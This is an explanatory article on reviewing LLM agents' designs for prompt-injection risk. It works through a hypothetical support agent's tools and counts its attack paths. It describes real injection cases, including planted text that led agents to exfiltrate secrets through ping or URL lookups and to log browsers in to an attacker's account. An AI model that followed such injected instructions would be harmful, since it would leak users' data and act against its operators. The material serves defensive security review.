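# Architectural review for prompt injection vulnerabilities in LLM agents

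## What an architectural review looks for

An architectural review for prompt injection examines the design of a large language model (LLM) agent to find out whether an outsider's text can steer the agent and how much harm could result. An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function that does something like read a mailbox, query a database or send a message. Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes it act against the wishes of the agent's developer or user. The reviewer studies the agent's components, the data that flows between them and the permissions each one holds.

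### From text to action

A hypothetical support agent at an online shop has five tools: read_ticket returns the text of a support ticket, which anyone can write; fetch_url loads any web address; lookup_customer returns any customer's record; send_email writes to any recipient; and issue_refund refunds up to $200. An employee asks the agent to deal with a complaint about a late parcel. The agent's code first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the five tools, the employee's request, and any notes in memory from earlier sessions. The model then outputs a tool call, in this case the name read_ticket and a ticket number.

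Ordinary code, not the model, reads the output, runs the function and adds the ticket's text to the context. It then calls the model again with the longer context. The model may output another call, such as lookup_customer, and the process repeats until the model outputs a closing reply instead. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop of repeated tool calls.

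At each step, the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The developer's instructions come early in the sequence and the ticket comes late. Markers usually show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model computes its next token from everything that came before. A sentence in the ticket can therefore change which tool the model calls next, just as a sentence from the developer can. The agent needs this property to be useful, because it could not answer a ticket that had no effect on its next step.

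*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, represents the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (retrieved documents, tool results, web pages and memory). In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the text in u. For example, a visitor to a shop's public chatbot might type a message that gets it to recommend a competitor. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in d, and the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV. A recruiter's system passes the CV to a model for scoring, and the model follows the hidden line and approves the applicant. An attacker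 could plant instructions in the support agent's tickets in the same way.

Both kinds of injection override somebody's instructions, so neither can occur without instructions to override. They differ somewhat from a jailbreak, which attacks the model's safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse.

The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks on applications that paste a user's text into a prompt. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to text that an application retrieves itself.

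### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on the language that programs use to query databases. A website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds a query by pasting a visitor's input directly into a command. A visitor can type a quotation mark followed by more SQL, which closes the value early and makes the database run the rest as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so nothing in the value can alter the command's structure, and developers don't have to predict what attackers might type.

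A model has no equivalent of the placeholders in SQL queries, which keep data separate from instructions. Developers can put delimiters round the ticket, or choose a model trained to favour the developer's instructions over retrieved text, and either may make an attack less likely to succeed. But David C argues that both try to impose a distinction between data and instructions that doesn't exist inside the model. Remedies for SQL injection, and for older problems such as buffer overflows, work because the machine handles data and instructions differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

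He prefers to classify the problem as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that someone without those privileges manages to misuse. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a model "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He therefore estimates the damage from an injection as the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the support agent, that means asking what a stranger could do with lookup_customer and send_email.

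History is another reason David C's title says prompt injection "may be worse" than SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already ran on SQL, and better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a repeat as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because SQL injection declined once software frameworks could apply a complete fix by default, and prompt injection has no such fix.

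He bases this argument on how models work, and hedges it by saying there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences inside the model. It cites their long record of doing so, first against image classifiers and then against LLMs. Practitioners have moved towards the same view. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of LLM security risks, told the security company ReversingLabs that three years ago the problem had looked comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that the comparison had proved false.

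The comparison has a second problem. A database should never execute a customer's name, but people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of one item in a project's issue tracker. The agent opens the item, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. The text it read has changed the task in a way the user welcomes. They say this differs from an injection in where the text came from and how much it changed the task. So even if a model tracked the origin of every token perfectly, someone designing the system would still have to decide which outside instructions should count, and for what. A reviewer can ask to see that decision.

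### What the reviewer examines

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing limits at the action boundary, meaning the interfaces through which the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. An architectural review checks whether such limits exist and hold. The reviewer traces paths from sources to sinks. A source is a point where untrusted content enters the context, and a sink is a tool or output through which the agent can disclose data or change something. Untrusted content is any text or image that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written or altered. For each path, the reviewer assumes the model follows any instructions in the untrusted content, then looks for ordinary code that would still prevent the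 harm.

In one of the paper's cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran ping without asking. Ping looks up the address of the machine it contacts, and that lookup can carry the machine's name to a server the attacker controls. Text in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and send them out as part of a machine name. A reviewer who knew how ping works could have found this gap by reading the list of pre-approved commands, without composing an attack. The gap would have existed whichever model the agent used.

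Attack testing can prove that someone can exploit a path in the running system, which an architectural review alone does not. If the attacks fail, the result is hard to interpret, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of what an attacker might write. Damianakis and Psounis count about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of only 50 tokens, given a vocabulary of 100,000.

Measuring a model's resistance means running a set of known injections against it and reporting how many succeed. A reviewer can infer little about an agent's security from this rate without knowing what the agent can do when an injection succeeds. Even a low rate leaves a risk because attackers can try again. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time, leaving 1% to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting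 through at least once, and real attackers improve their attempts as they go. A resistant model is still useful because fewer attacks then reach the limits enforced in code.

Runtime detection, the last neighbouring activity, uses software to inspect inputs, model outputs or actions during use and to flag or block suspected injections. An architectural review can take place before the system has any live traffic, and it treats a detector as another component that sometimes makes mistakes.

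An architectural review can approve limits on what an agent does, and those limits can stay fixed while the agent's behaviour varies. If send_email can write only to the customer who opened the ticket, for example, that holds on every run. A review cannot approve the behaviour itself in advance, and for this reason Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, doubts that reviewing a design can do much for agents. He told ReversingLabs that people can inspect and sign off traditional software because it is fixed, whereas an agent produces its behaviour afresh on each run. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting them.

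The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents, because the right limits depend on the current task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that needs permission to comment on one particular issue and then, a sentence later, permission only to summarise it. A reviewer can't specify those permissions in advance, but can check what mechanism sets them and whether outside text can influence it. A support agent with a narrow job is an easier case.

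Whoever has to accept the risk usually commissions the review. That may be the product owner, the organisation's security team, or a customer about to buy an agent from a supplier. The review is easiest to act on before anyone has written the code, when removing a tool only means editing a diagram. A second review just before release is worthwhile because developers often build something different from the design. After release, the reasons to review again are incidents and changes, such as a new tool, a wider permission, or a new source of outside text. Replacing the model also matters a good deal unless ordinary code enforces the agent's limits, in which case it matters less.

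The client gets a map of the agent's sources, sinks and paths, and a list of findings. Each finding records one weakness with its path, evidence, severity and remedy. The reviewer also states the residual risk, which is the harm still possible after the recommended changes. David C observes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM, so a reviewer may advise the client not to build it.

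### OWASP's ranking and its incident data

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists that developers and security teams use to set priorities. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which Wilson founded, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition, including the one from August 2026. Earlier editions were based on practitioners' votes, but for 2026 the vote carried 75% of the weight and incident records carried 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on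 those records alone, so its first place depended on the vote.

OWASP explains the gap by a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count can't show it. The count would also be low if few attackers had tried, if companies didn't disclose successful attacks, if victims never noticed them, or if the database recorded leaks that began with an injection only as leaks. Choosing between these explanations requires data on how often attackers try and how often they succeed, in organisations with strong defences and with weak ones, which a count of published incidents doesn't include. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, states without qualification that low counts mean the defences are working, but the data don't establish this.

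The vote is some evidence, because practitioners see attacks and near misses that never become public, and they have agreed on this point from one edition to the next. But a vote records what people worry about, and some of the project sponsors listed by OWASP (2026) sell products for securing AI. The ranking is still useful, but it needs support from other sources.

Damianakis and Psounis list working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything and one that ran an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot. These exploits show that prompt injection works on widely used products. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. That is about one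 per 100,000 addresses, so an agent browsing at random would seldom meet an injection. The support agent is more exposed because anyone can reach it by filing a ticket.

The list's third entry, Excessive Agency, is more useful to a reviewer than the dispute over its first. It means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The entry rose from sixth place, and Help Net Security reports that the vote and the incident data agreed on this one. OWASP's advice on prompt injection is similarly to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to constrain what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. However, the list treats the model as a component of an application. For a model with tools, memory and downstream effects, its leaders refer readers to a separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, so an agent that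 can send email and pay refunds falls under that list too.

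## Mapping what the agent reads and what it can do

The reviewer first lists everything the agent reads and everything it can do, then draws a data-flow diagram showing how text and data move between the parts of the system. All the later steps rely on the list and the diagram, so an input missing from them will probably go unexamined. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a guidance page for engineers, advises mapping the real system, including how it constructs prompts, reads memory, calls tools, takes in outside data and asks people for approval.

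### The evidence to request

The reviewer asks the team that built the agent for:

- the system prompts now in use, including those of any secondary agents
- the tool definitions the model receives (each tool's name, description and parameters) and the code that runs when the model calls the tool
- the code that assembles the context
- the credentials each tool uses and their scopes, meaning the data and operations each credential permits
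- a list of connected servers, with who runs each one
- the memory stores, with a note of what can write to them and when the agent reads them back
- logs from a sample of real sessions, with the full text sent to the model at each step

A tool often permits more than its description suggests. Suppose the description of lookup_customer mentions only the customer who opened the ticket, but the function accepts any customer number and its database account can read the whole customer table. The inventory should then list the whole table as data the agent can read.

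The code shows what text could reach the model, including an error message that appears once in ten thousand sessions and that a sample of logs will miss. The logs show what did reach the model, which often includes text the developers didn't know about because their software framework added it. A good exercise is to trace each passage in one logged context to the code responsible for it. Any passage that nobody can explain goes into the inventory as a source of unknown origin.

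### Drawing the diagram

A basic data-flow diagram shows external entities (people and systems outside the reviewer's control), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities. Even a fairly modest system like this has too many flows to keep in one's head.

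One of the flows is named "validated emails". The example given of validation is a check for duplicates, which doesn't change who wrote the email. The flow can still carry text written by outsiders, and the reviewer should mark it that way.

For an agent, it helps to draw the context as a separate data store, with an arrow for each input. The support agent's diagram has arrows into the context from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the employee's request, memory and the results of all five tools. One arrow leads from the context to the model, and another from the model to the code that runs the tools. That code has arrows to the ticket system, the web, the customer database, the mail server and the payment system.

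A diagram has little room for detail, so a written description should accompany it. Mbaka and colleagues (cited in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues) found that written descriptions were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis had missed anything.

### Asking who could have written each input

Next to each arrow into the context, the reviewer names everyone who could have written or altered the text, rather than the system that stores it. The shop owns its ticket system and customer database, but anyone can write a ticket, and customers typed their own names and delivery notes into the database.

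The answer "our own user wrote it" also needs checking, because it depends on how the system recognises its users. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can instruct through messaging apps. It places 119 of them at the point where messages enter the system. The recurring cause was that OpenClaw identified authorised senders by fields that can change on the messaging platform, so a reviewer who had labelled those messages "from the owner" would have been wrong.

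The model reads tool descriptions to choose a tool, so whoever writes them can influence that choice. They are easy to overlook because they look like configuration. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep data between requests, points out that a malicious description can take effect before any tool returns anything. This matters most for tools that come from outside. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard in which the server that offers the tools also supplies their descriptions. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, adds that the protocol introduced other inputs that older threat models leave out, including the addresses of a server's resources and server requests for the model to generate text or for the user to provide information.

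Stored memory and instruction files can carry an injection from one session to another. *Bad Memory* (2026) examines files in the workspace of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both agents load an instruction file at the start of every session, whether or not it is relevant, and may read files of preferences or past decisions when they seem relevant to the task. An outsider who can change the instruction file can reach the model in every session. The reviewer needs to know who can write to each file, which may include the agent itself after it has read untrusted content. OpenClaw similarly loads "skills", instruction files that users can download from a public registry, and Suwansathit and colleagues report that it treats them as trusted instructions.

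Reviewers should ask who can write to retrieved documents, just as they do for tickets. A company wiki may be open to every employee and several contractors, and a shared folder may accept files from customers. File names can also carry outside text, because whoever uploads a file chooses its name, and a tool that lists a folder puts the names in the context even if the agent never opens the files. Error messages can repeat outside text too, for instance when a database includes the value it rejected or a website returns its own error page.

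Reviewers also commonly miss inputs that come from other agents. If one agent reads a web page and sends a summary to another, the page's author may have shaped the summary. The reviewer should label the summary with everyone who could have written anything the first agent read.

Where the text enters also affects how strongly it steers the model. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared several entry points for a coding agent running GPT-5.4. Success rates peaked at 30% for injections in data files and 19% for those in code files, while injections in the prompt reached 100% in several of the tests. Injections were generally more effective in channels that carry instructions than in material the agent encountered while working. Although these figures come from one model doing one kind of work, they are a good reason to find out early who can edit anything the agent loads as instructions.

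### The support agent's tools

The table lists the answers for the support agent. The second column covers each tool as a possible source, and the last column covers it as a possible sink.

| Tool | Who could have written what it returns | Private data it can bring into the context | What it can disclose or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Anyone | Whatever the customer put in the ticket | Nothing |
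| fetch_url | Whoever controls the web page | None from public pages; internal pages if the agent's server can reach them | Discloses whatever the model puts in the requested address |
| lookup_customer | The shop's staff, and customers for the fields they fill in | Any customer's record | Nothing |
| send_email | The mail system, which may quote an error from the recipient's server | None | Sends any text to any recipient |
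| issue_refund | The payment system | The result of the refund | Pays out up to $200 a call |

The lookup_customer function can expose the agent to prompt injection, even though it looks like a trusted internal tool. A customer could put an injection in a delivery note, which the agent could then read when an employee asks about the order. The reviewer should check which fields the function returns, because leaving out free-text fields would remove most of the risk.

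The fetch_url tool is both a source and a sink, though it is easy to classify as read-only. It is a source because the page's author writes the text it returns. It is a sink because it sends the requested address to a server, and the model can put a long string of its choosing after the site's name. If the model follows an injected instruction to put a customer's phone number there, the request delivers the number to the attacker's server, which can log it and return a blank page. The agent has then disclosed the number without sending an email or changing a record.

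A list of approved websites reduces this risk but may not remove it. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm bypassed such a list by requesting nonexistent subdomains of an approved site. As with the ping command in Claude Code, the name lookup sent the data out, and anyone able to watch the unencrypted traffic could read it. The firm also sent data out through Google searches by combining it with unusual search terms whose use it could monitor. The reviewer should therefore fill in the last column for every tool that contacts another machine, even if its name begins with "get" or "read".

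### Trail of Bits' zones and violations

Trail of Bits published that account in January 2026, and it includes a general model of agents built into web browsers. These agents can read pages and click on things while the user is logged in to email, a bank or a social network. The model divides the system into four trust zones, meaning parts whose contents the same party controls and which deserve the same degree of trust:

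- the chat context, which covers the agent's program on the user's machine, the conversation so far and any local state
- third-party servers, mainly the model itself when another company hosts it
- browsing origins, which are the websites the user visits, each one a separate zone with its own private data
- the external network, meaning the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and malicious documents

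Each tool moves data from one zone to another. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes of violation.

| Class | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent loads a web page or a PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and on to the model's host if that is another company | The agent reads the user's personal data from an online service |
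| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to a website |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | The agent requests a web address |

INJECTION alone lets an attacker put false information into the agent's answers. With CTX_OUT, the attacker can also leak the conversation. If the agent has CTX_IN as well, the attacker can make it fetch private data and leak that.

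Trail of Bits carried out the three-part combination against real browsers. The user asked the agent about a page the attacker had written, and the page's text entered the context (INJECTION). Following that text, the agent opened a second website where the user had an account. The browser automatically sent the user's login cookies, so the website returned a private page, and its contents also entered the context (CTX_IN). The agent then opened a URL containing a name from the private page (CTX_OUT). The second website had no fault for its owner to fix, because it had received a valid request from a logged-in user's browser.

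Another attack combined INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN and sent no data out through the agent. The attacker's page contained an injection and a sign-in link to the attacker's own account, like the links some websites email in place of a password. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link, which logged the browser in to that account. A user who didn't notice might then enter personal information, which the attacker could read later. A reviewer who looks only for ways that data can leave would miss this path.

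The classes transfer to the support agent with a little adjustment. Its INJECTION tools are read_ticket, fetch_url and lookup_customer, which returns some fields that customers fill in. lookup_customer is also a CTX_IN tool because it returns customer records, while send_email and fetch_url are CTX_OUT tools. issue_refund most closely matches REV_CTX_IN because it changes a record in a system that the shop trusts.

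The zones are less reliable when one website holds text by many people. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent leaked the names of the user's contacts. The message and the contacts came from the same website, so a diagram with one zone per website would have shown no boundary between them. The reviewer also has to identify who wrote each part of the page.

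Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers it attacked, because the vendors declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, so readers can't check how common these flaws were or whether they have been fixed. (It does name Perplexity's Comet browser in a separate audit.) The zone model depends less on those names, since anyone can work out from a tool's code which zones it connects. The firm mainly recommends that browser makers extend the web's same-origin policy, which restricts one website's access to another's data, to agents.

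### Measuring how far the harm can go

A diagram that shows every path can make all agents look equally alarming. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, offers three measures for comparing them. The reachable surface is what the agent can read, which systems it can use, what it can do in them and where it can send data. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

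OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one alone. But by then it has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route, so the approval step reduces the effective blast radius by less than it first appears to.

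The support agent has no approval step. It can reach every customer's record, any mailbox or website, and some of the shop's money. The only limit in its tools is the $200 cap on each refund call, so an injection that caused the agent to issue 50 refunds could lose the shop $10,000. If the payment system required a person to approve each refund, the agent could not pay out any money on its own, but the customer records would be just as exposed.

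OpenAI advises tracing each path from untrusted text to the action it could request, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. Its example is a coding agent that reads a file with instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The system prompt might prohibit this, but OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. Rules in the code repository can block both changes whatever the model outputs, and the agent's credentials can let it propose changes but not merge them. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful. The map should mark the repository rules as the boundary and leave out the system prompt.

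OpenAI also recommends putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment system should enforce its own thresholds. Advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews requests, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically, according to OpenAI. A human approver counts as a boundary only if they can tell what is about to happen. OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

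The guide defines the three measures but gives no units for them. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a leaked customer list is worse than $10,000 of refunds, and the guide has no method for settling it. OpenAI, which sells agents, presents no evidence that the measures predict incidents. The measures are still useful in a review because they require the reviewer to separate what an agent can reach from which actions it can complete.

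### What STRIDE and MAESTRO add

Many security teams already have a method for examining data-flow diagrams, most commonly STRIDE, which Microsoft staff devised in the 1990s. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (a false claim of identity), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that the reviewer checks every element of the diagram for each kind of threat.

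This finds ordinary weaknesses that make an injection easier to carry out or more harmful. For the support agent, reviewers would ask whether someone could pose as an employee (spoofing) and whether the logs would show an investigator that a refund followed an instruction in a ticket (repudiation).

STRIDE has no category for text that changes which actions a program takes. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to the email system described earlier and compared the results with the OWASP list of LLM risks. The STRIDE-inspired method didn't identify prompt injection. The other two, which have their own lists of attacks on AI, identified it in all four processes studied. None of the three identified excessive agency or supply-chain weaknesses. The study covered only one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP entries, so it is weak evidence of how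 the methods compare in general.

Other researchers have fitted prompt injection into STRIDE by adding their own knowledge of the attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) supplements a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant with published lists of AI attacks, and treats every flow across a security boundary as a possible entry point for attacks. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE's six categories to five components of MCP and puts most of the threats under tampering and information disclosure. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to agents. Reviewers can therefore classify a prompt injection under STRIDE once they have thought of it, but the six original categories won't help them think of it.

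In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, the security consultancy Bishop Fox compares STRIDE and MAESTRO. It finds STRIDE hard to apply to agents because STRIDE assumes that each component has a fixed role, whereas an agent is a process that also stores data, carries data and acts for people. Bishop Fox thinks STRIDE is enough when an agent only looks things up in an internal database of approved vendors and travel profiles, because an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. That seems too generous to STRIDE, because if a vendor can edit its own entry, a model may act on what the vendor wrote, whereas an ordinary program would only display it.

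MAESTRO is a newer method designed for agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents interact with users and other software. A team using MAESTRO breaks its system down into these layers, considers a list of threats for each one, and looks for threats that cross layers. It then rates the risks, plans remedies, puts them in place, and monitors the result.

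The method helps reviewers notice parts of the system that a diagram of tools and text may leave out, such as software libraries, container images and monitoring dashboards that display private data. Its coverage of prompt injection is surprisingly limited. The threat lists for the seven layers include related threats, such as manipulating an agent's goals or getting it to misuse its tools, but Huang names prompt injection only in a later section on types of agent. There he describes it as a way to get harmful output past safety filters, which is closer to a jailbreak.

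Bishop Fox fills the gap by placing prompt injection in MAESTRO's ecosystem layer, giving the example of an airline's response that tells a booking agent to skip approval. It suggests sanitising external data before the model sees it, which works only if the software can recognise an injection. The layers also split up the attack path, because the airline's response belongs to the ecosystem layer while Bishop Fox assigns the agent's excessive access to the approval database to the infrastructure layer. A team working through one layer at a time might never connect them. It makes sense to trace the paths first and then use MAESTRO's lists to look for missing components.

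### How maps go wrong

Reviewers often first see an agent after it has been deployed. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, report that the security teams they talk to have agents in production but no threat models for them. At that point, the quickest way to map what an agent reads and what it can do is to work from its documentation, which may be wrong.

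*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. One illustrative tool is described as a weather query, but its code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A reviewer who read only the description would record that the tool changes nothing and sends data to one recipient.

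The 9.93% calls for caution because Shi and colleagues used an automated checker that itself relies on an LLM, and a small share of the servers accounted for most of the faulty tools. The most common fault was a description that promised more than the code could do. This makes the map too large, which wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't hide a path. Undeclared effects are more dangerous because they can hide one. Missing information can too. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that 3,093 of 10,831 servers had tools whose descriptions omit what the tools return. The reviewer needs that information to know what text will enter the context.

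If a supplier won't share a tool's code, the reviewer can call the tool in a test environment and record its network traffic and the changes it makes. The reviewer should mark each entry on the map as based on code, observation or the supplier's claims.

Even an accurate map goes out of date when somebody adds a tool, and newer tools are more likely to be sinks. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 publicly available tools, in which tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

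A tool can change after the agent has been given access to it. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write after an update. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server deliberately changes what a tool does after the user has agreed to it. OpenAI advises keeping a register of approved tools, with an owner and an expected effect for each, and blocking newly exposed actions until the owner has reviewed them. For the support agent, the register could start as the table above, with added columns for the owner and the version of the code that the reviewer read. If a developer later adds a tool for searching old tickets, the new row will show another source that anyone can write to. A search could return an injection months after its author filed the ticket.

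## Finding dangerous combinations of access

Tools can be dangerous in combination even when each looks harmless on its own, as most in the support agent's tool table do. Reading a ticket, for example, changes nothing, and looking up a customer sends no data out. The reviewer therefore next uses three short tests to search the map for combinations an attacker could use.

### The three tests

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

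- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could put an attacker's text or images in front of the model
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

People tend to underestimate the last of these, the ability to send data out. Any tool that can make a web request provides it, even if the tool only loads images, and so does a link the user clicks. GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities. It could read issues strangers had filed in public projects, read private projects, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people have found this weakness, and says the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route for sending data out. Someone who connects tools from several suppliers has no vendor to block that route for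 them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- [B] it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- [C] it "can change state or communicate externally"

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, Meta says the agent must not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's rule adapts Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells programmers working on Google's browser to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

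Developers can often drop a property by narrowing a tool instead of deleting it. Meta applies its rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can drop [A] by letting the bot read mail only from trustworthy senders, or drop [B] by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To drop [C], the developer can let the bot send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

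Source-sink analysis predates LLMs. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs a source, "a way to influence the system", and a sink, "a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context". The path from source to sink may involve private data, but the definition doesn't require it.

OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The source was an email that read like ordinary office correspondence. It directed the model to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to an outside service, which was the sink. The attack worked in 50% of trials with one particular user request. OpenAI says filters on incoming text don't usually catch such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. Each of the three tests avoids this difficulty because it depends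 on what the agent can reach, not on how an attack is worded.

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Source-sink analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider receives private data | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The agent pays out money or changes an important record | Missed | Caught if the reviewer counts the system as sensitive | Caught |
| The agent sends an attacker's message from a trusted address | Missed | Caught if the reviewer counts the mail account as sensitive | Caught |
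| The agent gives its own user false information | Missed | Missed | Caught if the reviewer lists the reply as a sink |
| Injected text does its harm in a later session | Missed if the reviewer checks each session alone | Missed if the reviewer checks each session alone | Caught if memory is on the map |

Source-sink analysis covers the most cases, but almost any useful agent that reads outside text has at least one source and one sink. The reviewer therefore has to list the paths from source to sink and judge each one, which takes longer than answering three yes-or-no questions.

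The answers also depend on the agent's settings. A connector that the customer adds can supply the missing property. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), which compares 100 agent products and is hosted by the security vendor Adversa AI, advises scoring every agent twice, once as shipped and once as the customer has configured it.

### Counting the support agent's paths

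The support agent has all three capabilities in the trifecta and all three properties in the Rule of Two. To find out what the shop should change, the reviewer writes out the paths.

Suppose the shop has already made some small repairs. The lookup_customer function no longer returns text that customers typed freely, and send_email reports only whether a message went out, so the only remaining sources are read_ticket and fetch_url. The read_ticket function opens only the ticket in hand, and fetch_url can't reach internal pages, which leaves the customer database as the one private store. The paths are then:

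- Theft of customer records: read_ticket or fetch_url, then lookup_customer, then send_email or fetch_url. Two sources, one store and two ways out give 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 paths.
- Refunds nobody is owed: read_ticket or fetch_url, then issue_refund, which gives 2 paths.
- An attacker's messages sent from the shop's address: read_ticket or fetch_url, then send_email, which gives 2 paths.

That makes eight paths, of which a reviewer who used only the trifecta would have found four. One of the theft paths starts and ends at fetch_url, which is both a source and a sink.

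Removing fetch_url leaves three paths, all starting at read_ticket. That is a large improvement for a single deletion, and the shop may lose little if employees can open customers' links themselves. But one path remains for each kind of harm, so a stranger who files a ticket can still steal records, obtain refunds and send messages in the shop's name.

The number of paths is useful for comparing possible repairs, but it's a poor measure of risk. A path that exposes the whole customer table counts the same as one that sends a nuisance email. The number also changes with small details of the map. If lookup_customer still returned customers' delivery notes, there would be three sources and 12 paths. For agents with dozens of tools, software can count the paths.

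### A repair that fails

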